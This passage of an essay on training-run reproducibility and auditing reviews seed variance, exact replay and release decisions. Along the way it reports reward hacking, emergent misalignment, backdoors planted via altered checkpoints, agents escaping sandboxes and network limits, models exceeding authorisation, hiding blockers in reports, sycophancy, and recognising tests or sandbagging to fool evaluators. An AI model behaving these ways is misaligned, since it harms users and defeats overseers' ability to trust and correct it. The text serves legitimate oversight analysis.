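Those significance tests were accurate for the particular models. They were misleading only as evidence about the reward, because a thousand answers from one model all come from one training run. Similarly, a laboratory that measures a thousand tablets from one batch learns almost nothing about how much batches differ.

Suppose the true rate of harmful answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and averages 20%. A yes-or-no result with a 20% chance has a standard deviation of 40 points. With *k* runs and *m* independent questions for each, the usual error in the estimated average is

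√(5²/*k* + 40²/(*km*)).

Testing one run on 1,000 questions gives an error of 5.2 points, and using 10,000 questions reduces it only to 5.0. Testing five runs on 200 questions each also takes 1,000 answers, but the error falls to 2.6 points. A researcher who ignored the differences between runs and treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report an error of about 1.3 points for either 1,000-answer plan.

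Jose and Stastny (2026) show in *Shallow Beliefs* how to analyse a small number of runs. They trained models with reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learn to cheat in this way, known as reward hacking, sometimes become misaligned more broadly, acting against their developers' intentions in other situations too.

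Jose and Stastny tested whether first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable would prevent this. They scored each finished model on how often it misbehaved in simulated conversations and in two scenarios where it could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. The documents appear to have increased misbehavior. The four runs that started with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

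The error bars on their main chart pool the test results from all the runs in a group, which they acknowledge can understate the variation between runs. They therefore also reduced each run to a single score and compared the nine scores. If the documents made no difference, all 126 ways of dividing the nine scores into groups of four and five would be equally likely. Only the actual division gives a difference this large, so the chance of such a result would be 1/126, or about 0.008.

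With three runs per group, the same calculation cannot give a p-value below 0.10. Six scores can form two groups of three in 20 ways, and swapping the groups always gives an equally large difference in the other direction, so the minimum is 2/20. This test would therefore have missed the usual threshold of 0.05 even if all three of Mendi and Bent's models with the extra reward had scored far above the other three.

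Nine runs are enough here because the groups don't overlap. But all nine used the same starting model and coding problems, so another model might respond differently to the documents. The comparison also covers only runs that learned to cheat, so it measures how misaligned those models became but not how often a run starts cheating.

### Large effects and shared patterns

Some differences are probably too large to come from a change of seed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model does what it thinks will score well with its grader, the automated process that scores its work. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents that made a claim about the grader and another copy on documents that made the opposite claim, then compared how the copies behaved.

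One test gave the model a reason to break a promise to finish a task. A late version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewards honesty. This 78-point gap is far larger than any seed effect described above. An earlier version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time under the same two conditions, and a different seed could more easily explain that 16-point gap.

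Højmark and colleagues conclude that o3 focused more on the grader as reinforcement learning went on. They compared two versions from the same reinforcement learning run. Repeating the fine-tuning can make the measurement of each version more reliable, but it can't show whether a second reinforcement learning run would have produced the same tendency.

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, compared 18 such runs, each of which trained one of two small models further on mathematics. Other groups had done 16 of the runs with reinforcement learning, and he did the other two himself. Among competition problems that the starting model rarely solved, he checked whether independent runs improved on the same ones.

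On average they did. Even a perfect guess at the shared pattern would have a correlation of only about 0.9 with the average of these runs, because some noise remains, but 0.9 is high. A single run is much less predictable:

| Share of the variance in one run's gains | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern shared with other runs | 28% | 36% |
| Noise from testing | 5% | 7% |
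| Specific to the run (the remainder) | 67% | 57% |

Averaging explains how both findings can be true. Averaging eight independent runs reduces the variance they don't share to an eighth. For the Qwen model, the shared part then makes up 0.36/(0.36 + 0.64/8), or about 82%, of the variance in the average, and the square root of 0.82 is about 0.9. A developer who releases one model gets the result of a single run, without this reduction in variance.

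The remainder is probably smaller for runs of a single recipe, because Duan's runs differed in data and methods as well as seeds. The starting model mattered more than the problem. Average gains on the two starting models had a correlation of only 0.25. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that models that share a pretraining run fail on similar prompts. However, Duan studied mathematics, and nobody has shown that safety training follows the same pattern.

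### When only some runs go wrong

An average can hide the outcome that matters most. Suppose a developer carries out ten runs of each of two invented recipes:

| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% in all ten runs | 0% in nine runs, 50% in one |
| Average over the runs | 5% | 5% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0 | 15.8 points |
| Runs that exceed a limit of 10% | None | One |

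Testing one model from recipe A gives a fair picture of the rest. A developer who tests one model from recipe B has a 90% chance of seeing no harm, and may then describe the recipe as safe. Even if another developer truthfully attests that it followed recipe B, there is still a 10% chance that its model is dangerous. But recipe B is easier to manage if the tests work, because the bad model is so much worse than the others that even a short test would catch it.

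Two models that misbehave at the same rate can also do so in different ways, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out. One might give dangerous medical advice while the other lies about its work. Researchers therefore need to publish results for each type of behaviour in each run.

Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce recipes like B. A common method has the model try each problem several times and strengthens the attempts that score better than the others. If no attempt uses a particular cheat, the training can't reinforce it. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying the cheat on each attempt and makes 1,500 attempts during training. About 22% of runs would never try it (0.999^1500). In the rest, training could reinforce the cheat and make it more common. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the runs that learned to cheat ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time.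 Misalignment rose in those runs, but not in runs that never learned to cheat.

The timing is partly predictable, however. *SimHack* (2026) describes a method that predicts when detectable reward hacking will begin. Its predictions held up when the researchers changed the model size, learning rate, number of attempts or order of the problems. A developer could use it to compare the risks of different recipes before training, although the researchers don't claim that it reproduces every detail of a real run.

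*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) comes closest to counting how often a distinct bad behaviour appears. Schreiber and Goldstein studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 openly available models on computer code with security flaws, and a second copy of each on secure code for comparison. They used two seeds and scored the models' answers from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the other copy.

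Two of the 12 models were misaligned with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither. These are the five that showed the effect at least once:

| Model | Difference with first seed | Difference with second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
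| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Counting significant results may exaggerate the differences between seeds. Llama's 0.99 fell short of significance, while Qwen3-235B's 1.02 reached it. The three inconsistent models may have had a moderate effect in every run that reached significance only once, rather than a behaviour that was present in one run and absent in another. An average score can't distinguish these possibilities, but the full distribution of answers from each run might.

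The seed also affected when the misalignment began. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies during training and found that stopping early usually avoided the problem while keeping most of what the model had learned. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe copy was from step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A training standard that required developers to stop at step 20 would therefore have produced an acceptable model in one run and a misaligned one in the other, even though both developers had complied. Both runs would have produced an acceptable model if the standard had instead required developers to test saved copies and keep the last safe one.

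Researchers disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different training schedules and found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned. This suggests the effect comes more from the data than from a chance path through training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect much more brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, and the researchers suspect it partly reflects the choice of data and tests.

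None of these studies of misbehaviour repeated a recipe often enough to estimate how often a rare outcome occurs. If a behaviour appears in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that it won't appear in any of five runs.

### What a new run is likely to repeat

The results that recur are mostly strong, direct effects of the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals under every seed that Fraser and colleagues tried, and every Greek run reasoned in Greek. A developer could reasonably expect another run to show the same effects. Less dependable results include the exact failure rate, small differences between recipes, when a side effect begins, and whether a borderline side effect appears at all. Safety standards often depend on these less dependable results, because a difference of a few points can decide whether a model meets a release limit.

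Even the strong effects recur only if the recipe is the same. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a set of ethical rules for sending out trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the rules and making the most money led to the same choice. When they gave it cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the rules 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit, the rate fell to 13%.

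That change is far larger than any of the seed effects above, and an auditor who compared only the size and source of the two data sets could easily miss it. Ordinary conversation didn't reveal it either, because both models described the rules accurately and endorsed them about equally often.

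## Repeating a training run exactly

The last two sections covered retraining with a different seed. A developer could instead keep the seed and try to get the same weights again. A drug company cannot repeat a batch exactly, because the first batch used up its powder and the next delivery will differ slightly. But a training run is a calculation, and a developer can copy its data, code and starting weights exactly.

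In practice, repeating the calculation usually gives different weights, because computers round numbers.

### How rounding separates two runs

Suppose a computer keeps three digits of every number and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

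Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example that adds 10.02, 0.2 and a number close to 13.163. After rounding to 16 bits, the total is about 23.391 in one order and 23.375 in another.

Training involves many sums. GPUs, the chips that do most of this work, split each long sum among thousands of small processors and then combine the results. The seed does not control the order in which GPUs combine them. That order can depend on which processor finishes first, and it can also change with the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the software version.

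Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences carry forward and grow. Chang and colleagues started three runs with the same seed, code and weights, two on one machine and one on another with the same type of GPU. After a single step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between runs. The total difference was about 0.00025% of the size of the weights, but by step 100 it had reached about 2%.

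They also repeated one full pretraining run twice with its original seed. By step 2,500 of 69,369, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was already 86% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds. By the end, it was 94%.

### Same seed, different failures

To find out whether the reruns still behaved like the original, Chang and colleagues gave them the usual safety training and compared which jailbreak prompts the finished models failed on:

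| What the two models have in common | Correlation of failures |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The same seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same recipe, but different seeds | 0.814 |

Reusing the random seed closed only about 18% of the gap between separate runs and a shared one. The change of computers doesn't seem to explain the rest. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, yet their models correlated at only 0.851 with each other, compared with 0.839 and 0.842 with the original run's models. The researchers couldn't rule out chance as the cause of that small difference.

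To separate the effects of the starting weights and the text order, the researchers trained two more models. One combined the original run's starting weights with the text order from a run with a different seed, and the other did the reverse. Pairs that shared only the starting weights had a correlation of 0.822, as did pairs that shared only the text order. Pairs in the same comparison that shared neither had a correlation of 0.823, so neither factor had a detectable effect by itself. Sharing both may help a little because the two runs begin identically and take time to diverge.

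All the reruns copied a single original run, and their small advantage may not hold in general. On harmless prompts, models with the same seed agreed slightly less than models with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851).

The seed matters much more in post-training. The researchers post-trained 12 models twice with the same seeds but divided the work among the GPUs differently each time. The weights still differed, but the two versions' failures had a correlation of 0.9999 after the correction for sampling noise. This is probably because post-training is much shorter than pretraining and changes the weights far less. A developer who repeats these stages with the same base model and seeds can expect nearly the same refusals. That may not hold for reinforcement learning, which is more sensitive to chance.

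### Why an auditor needs an exact match

An auditor could rerun the training and accept a result that is close enough, but choosing the limit is hard. Before their main reruns, Chang and colleagues repeated the pretraining of a smaller model. They predicted that the new model's scores on 11 collections of text would stay within 1% of the original's. The largest difference was 4.7%, so a 1% limit would have rejected an honest rerun. When they repeated their own run, the two differed by up to 15.6% early in training.

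A looser limit gives cheaters an allowance to exploit, and requiring an exact match removes it. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers fooled an earlier scheme that compared weights approximately.

### Fixing the order of every calculation

Common training software has a deterministic mode, which repeats a calculation exactly on the same machine by fixing the order of the sums. Chang and colleagues hadn't turned it on. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry, although it can reduce speed by up to 37.9%. A developer has to turn on the deterministic mode before training begins, because nobody can reconstruct the order of the sums afterwards.

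An auditor may not have the same type of GPU as the trainer, and deterministic mode doesn't guarantee that two types will produce the same results. Srivastava and colleagues dealt with this by having the trainer do each calculation with 64-bit numbers, round the result to 32 bits, and record how it rounded. Results from two GPUs normally differ only in the last few of the 64 bits, so they usually match after rounding.

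Occasionally, though, the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. With whole numbers, for example, the trainer might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while the auditor gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded results near a boundary, and the auditor rounds those results the same way. The auditor must not copy the trainer's rounding direction when the result is far from a boundary. If the trainer got 1.9999 and rounded up to 2, an auditor with 2.0001 who also rounded up would get 3.

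With this method, the researchers got identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU. They trained an image model with 23 million weights from scratch and fine-tuned a language model with 117 million. Training took 20% to 40% longer, and auditing 30% to 70% longer. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer couldn't tell in advance which ones, so it had to log far more. For the language model, the log took at least 18 megabytes per 512 tokens. At that rate, training even a model that small on 400 billion tokens would need a log of about 14,000 terabytes.

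### Larger models, and what exactness costs

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoid the log by making every machine do the same arithmetic. They work for Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in such checks because it wants to train models on a network of computers whose owners don't trust one another.

Their software adds numbers in one fixed order on every machine. When a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, it may round once at the end or after each operation, so the software always rounds after each operation. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the software makes other chips do the same. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how many GPUs share the work. The order of the text doesn't depend on the number of GPUs either.

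The company used this software to pretrain a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, which took 48 GPUs about 28 days. This appears to be the largest complete pretraining run that outsiders can replay exactly on different hardware.

Gensyn says exactly repeatable training took about five times as long as ordinary training, not counting the time it spent calculating a cryptographic hash of the model at every step. With hashing included, ordinary software would have been about 6.7 times as fast. Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn used a tenth as much text as the developers of a similar open model. Its model scored 25.4 on average across a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for the other model.

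*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less computation and avoids rounding during the sums. In the example with 100, 0.4 and 0.4, a computer that kept four digits would get 100.8 in any order. The researchers train with 4-bit numbers, and the products of these have so few digits that a GPU can usually add thousands of them without rounding. The method checks whether each sum is certain to be exact and recalculates it if not.

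Training a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps gave identical results on AMD and Nvidia GPUs. Two hundred steps is a tiny part of a full run, but the method relies on a proof that each sum is exact, so a longer run should match too if the chips behave as the proof assumes.

| Work | Largest model shown | Length of training | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million weights | Fine-tuning on 1.1 million tokens | 20% to 40% for the trainer |
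| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion weights | Full pretraining on 400 billion tokens | About five times as long in total, before hashing |
| Rhyner and colleagues | 8 billion weights | 200 steps | 12% to 61% in speed tests with larger inputs |

Each team compared its method with a different kind of ordinary training, so the last column gives only a rough ranking.

Developers of much larger models are also working on repeatability. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek claims that its calculations are deterministic from pretraining to everyday use, with "minimal performance overhead". It wanted this for debugging and for consistency between stages of training. For both purposes, the company only needs to repeat calculations on its own machines, which is easier than letting an auditor repeat them elsewhere.

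Reinforcement learning needs extra care because developers often use one program to generate the model's answers and another to update its weights. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that the two programs can calculate quite different probabilities for the same text. One cause is that the program generating the answers handles prompts in groups, and the size of a group can change the order in which numbers are added. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), one early fix reduced that program's speed by about 61.5%. Another team cut the reduction to about 34% and helped extend the method to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

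### Checking a run in segments

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for verifying compliance with rules on large training runs, gave three reasons why a verifier couldn't simply repeat a whole run. The rerun's results would drift from the original's, the rerun would take as much computing, and the developer probably wouldn't want to reveal its data and weights. Exact replay removes the drift, and checking the run in segments reduces the computing.

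The developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and anything else needed to resume training. An auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the recorded text that came next and compares the result with the developer's hash. Gensyn saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides its run into about 810 segments. An auditor with one GPU can do the work of all 48 original GPUs, one after another, and combine the results in the same order. If that GPU ran at the same speed as the originals, a step would take about 22 minutes and a segment about 37 hours. The whole run would take more than three and a half years, so Gensyn wants many auditors to check different parts.

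Checking a random sample of segments works well against widespread cheating. If the developer altered 5% of the segments, a sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But each replay starts from a checkpoint that the developer supplied, so the developer could swap in a different model's weights at one point and every other segment would still replay perfectly. Checking 81 of the 810 segments would have only a 10% chance of catching this, and a 95% chance would require checking 770. Altering one segment may be enough, because a few training examples can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) therefore combines replay of a few suspicious segments with tests that need less computation and cover every segment.

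The developer must publish all the hashes before it learns which segments the auditors will check. Otherwise it could prepare an honest record for those segments alone.

If an auditor repeats the whole run and gets different weights, someone has to decide who is right. Under Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the two sides first compare hashes from the middle of the run. If these match, the disagreement began later; otherwise, it began earlier. Each comparison halves the part in dispute, so about ten are enough to find which of 810 segments contains the first difference. A judge then needs to recompute only that segment. *Verde* (2025) describes a similar procedure for cases where several parties train the same model. It works as long as at least one of them is honest.

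The secrecy problem remains, since auditors need access to the data, code and weights of every segment they replay.

### What an exact match proves

If every segment matches, the final weights came from the recorded data, code and settings. This is stronger evidence than a drug maker's batch record or Boeing's paperwork, in which a missing entry went unnoticed. If a developer did not record a training step that changed the weights, the replay would produce a different hash, and the auditor would know that the record was wrong even without knowing what was missing.

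However, an exact match doesn't show that the recipe reliably gives safe models. Replaying one run 59 times produces 59 copies of the same model, which is only one result. A company that always used the same seed and a fixed order of calculation would see no variation between repeats, and might wrongly conclude that its process was under control. Chang and colleagues cite a study of image models in which researchers made training deterministic and then changed one bit of one starting weight. The finished models varied in performance about as much as they did with any other source of randomness. Even a small correction to the training data could therefore have effects that replaying the old run would not predict.

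An exact match also doesn't show that this model is safe. It confirms what text the model was trained on, but not what the model learned from it, so it doesn't support Donaghy and colleagues' claim that an auditor can be certain which biases may be present in a model. In the experiment with the trading ships, changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples greatly altered the model's choices, and an auditor could replay either training run exactly without noticing the problem.

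Finally, a replay wouldn't reveal that a developer had trained many models with different seeds and submitted the one with the best safety score. To prevent this, the developer could commit to a seed before training starts, and auditors would need a way to check that it hadn't done other runs.

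## Frontier models: one main run and one release decision

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Their developers usually do the main pretraining run only once and often change the recipe partway through. An auditor with complete records could still replay the run exactly, but the records would include decisions that no written procedure had specified in advance.

### Changing a run on the way

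One of the fullest public records of such decisions is the logbook for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights that Meta trained on 992 GPUs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts over about two months. At times training also became unstable and the model's errors grew, so the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate (which controls how far the weights move at each step) and carried on. They also tried a different method of updating the weights partway through, then switched back when progress stalled.

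Meta had automated much of this work by the time it trained the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, on up to 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. Software handled all but three without significant help from staff. But Meta still changed the mix of text during the run, adding more mathematics, non-English text and recent web pages, and cutting back on text it had come to consider low quality. In post-training, it averaged the weights of models from different experiments, so the finished model doesn't come from just one run.

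OpenAI's more recent interventions were about safety. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for two weeks. It improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems and strengthened its alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. It held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter requirements, and restarted a large run that it had paused on 28 August.

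Another interruption came three weeks later. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an agent that was supposed to train offline got around a network restriction on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access.

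Engineers can accurately record all of these changes in a log, but the log can't show what they would do in a second run, when the hardware would fail at different times and the training might become unstable at a different point. A shared training procedure would therefore need rules for intervening, such as how far back to restart training after a sudden rise in errors and how much to lower the learning rate. If the only rule were that engineers may adjust the learning rate when necessary, two companies could both follow it and train their models quite differently.

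### Why identical runs don't accumulate

The obvious reason not to repeat a run is the computing time it takes. Meta reported that the largest Llama 3 model took about 30.8 million GPU-hours to train. On 16,000 GPUs, one run takes about 80 days, so the 59 successful runs needed to claim 95% reliability would take about 13 years.

Developers also have little commercial reason to repeat a recipe. A second run would probably produce a model about as capable as the first, while the same computers could train a better one with a new recipe. Developers therefore replace each recipe before learning much about how its results vary, which a tablet maker can learn from repeated batches.

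The changes can affect every stage. OpenAI says its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. It compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With one run of each recipe, nobody can tell how much of a modest difference between the two models is due to chance.

Post-training is cheaper, so developers do it more often, but they change that recipe too. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch in May 2024, and each involved new post-training. The April 2025 update went wrong, but even if all five had succeeded, they would have shown that OpenAI's staff were good at adjusting the recipe, not how reliably any one version of it worked.

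### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model turned out to be sycophantic. It tried too hard to please people, flattering them but also endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging them to act on impulse. This mattered more because ChatGPT as a whole had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

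OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the release. One was an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
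| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model behaved as it should | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |

None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. A drug specification gives each property a limit and a test method, but sycophancy had neither. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

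OpenAI thinks a combination of changes caused the sycophancy. It had tested several adjustments separately, including fresher data and better use of people's feedback and the model's memory of past conversations, and each looked beneficial. Together, they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, the score that had kept sycophancy in check during reinforcement learning. Drug scientists vary several settings at once to look for this kind of problem. But OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before releasing it, so testing more combinations wouldn't have helped much without a test for sycophancy.

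One of the new reward signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating to judge the result. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering and also improves its test score. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would still have missed the problem, as the old heparin tests did.

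Only the expert testers had doubts about the model. They hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because it felt wrong to some of its staff, and chose to release it. The company now calls this the wrong decision, though that is easier to see in hindsight. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that then caused no trouble, so it is hard to know how much weight their unease deserved.

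By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company can withdraw a model this quickly only if the model runs on its own computers. If it has published the weights, other people can keep using their copies.

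The change to the system prompt also shows a limit of any attestation about training. OpenAI altered the model's behaviour without changing its weights. A proof that covered the training run and the final weights would not cover the instructions and filters that a company adds around them.

OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions.

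### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons of this kind. It had planned to launch the model in October as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which came out at the start of September, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the new model.

Mint reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went ahead with work without asking permission, and sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. It also failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done, and OpenAI found it more deceptive than its predecessor. However, it was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. These results may be connected, since a model that has learned to keep going may also do so when it should stop and ask.

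*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Neither Rai nor Mint gives the passing threshold, the failure rates or the number of tests. Jain's wording suggests a near miss, but a reader can't tell whether the model narrowly failed one test or did badly on several, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to give up a launch date, but much weaker evidence of how unsafe the model was.

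OpenAI reportedly planned to train the base model further, which resembles reprocessing a rejected batch of a drug. This makes sense if the fault came from post-training, because the developer keeps the most expensive part of the work and replaces the part that went wrong, much as a tablet maker might crush badly pressed tablets and press the powder again. Further training wouldn't necessarily remove a fault that came from pretraining.

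Repeated attempts also make a pass less convincing. Suppose an unacceptable model has a 20% chance of passing the release tests. If a developer trains four such models, and their chances are independent, at least one will pass 59% of the time (1 − 0.8^4). The risk is greater if the developer uses the failed tests to guide the new training, because the next model may learn to handle those situations and little else. Some of the tests for a reprocessed model should therefore be new.

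OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. In its report on the launch, Bloomberg didn't mention whether the new Astra came from the same base model as GPT-6.1, so in manufacturing terms it may be a reprocessed batch or a new one.

Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. For example, a model might report that it had finished a program without mentioning that it couldn't run one of the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section on "blocker deception". Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still investigating the cause. The models also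 resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, and OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse.

One reason OpenAI gave for shelving GPT-6.1 was that the model reported its own work poorly. It then released GPT-6.2, which did worse than GPT-6 Astra on one measure of such reporting. These decisions may be consistent, because GPT-6.2 could be much better than GPT-6.1 and still slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra. But outsiders could check this only if OpenAI had published a limit in advance and the results for all three models. By contrast, a doctor who decides to use a CAR-T batch that failed its specification knows which limit it missed and by how much.

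### When a model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently because it is being tested, which a tablet or a finished aircraft can't do. Workers at Boeing could have taken more care in the weeks when the FAA signed for each aircraft, but the inspection itself couldn't change how a finished aircraft performed. A model may pick up clues that its task is artificial, such as a company with an implausible name or a password left in an obvious place. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the test results will be too favourable.

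In one of OpenAI's recent tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. For some of the hardest problems, OpenAI put a second flag in the system that runs the test, where the model was not supposed to look. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get the second flag in most of its attempts, and Astra never did. But in about half of its attempts, Astra wrote in its reasoning about how it would be graded, which OpenAI calls "metagaming".

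That figure could understate or overstate test awareness. A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, and those cases aren't counted. But a model that thinks about grading hasn't necessarily concluded that the situation is artificial, and it might have left the flag alone anyway. To find out whether awareness changed the model's behaviour, researchers would have to remove the clues, or persuade the model that the task was real, and see whether it broke the rules more often. The result also comes from a single test of a single model.

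How much damage awareness does depends heavily on how common it is. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 tests and sees no violations. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so only the unrecognised tests provide any information about ordinary use:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that provide information | Highest violation rate in ordinary use that the result allows (95% confidence) |
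|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 1% |
| 50% | 150 | 2% |
| 90% | 30 | 10% |
| 99% | 3 | 63% |

If Astra had recognised only half of the tests, a perfect score would still be reassuring. If it silently recognised nearly all, the score would provide about as much evidence as three good batches of tablets. The evaluator can't tell from the violations alone which row applies, and running more tests of the same kind helps little if the model recognises nearly all of them.

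Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra often showed awareness of being tested. It therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", Transformer reports. Transformer also quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra secretly tried to do worse on a test than it could, the company "would likely be unable to catch it". A model that hid a dangerous ability this way could avoid the restrictions that the ability would trigger.

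Astra didn't behave well in every test, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task attacks beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI adds for customers, and Astra 0% of the time. But in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack through a software supplier, according to Mint. Both tests concern staying within authorised limits, yet the models rank in opposite orders on them, so a treaty that required models to "stay within scope" would also have to specify the test.

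Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI did this in a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its programming tool. These tasks should contain fewer artificial clues than invented scenarios. But they include only situations that have already come up, and developers most want to know about dangerous ones that haven't. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did.

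### A safety case before training continues

If release tests become less informative, developers need other evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing frontier training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to older safety-critical industries. A safety case starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

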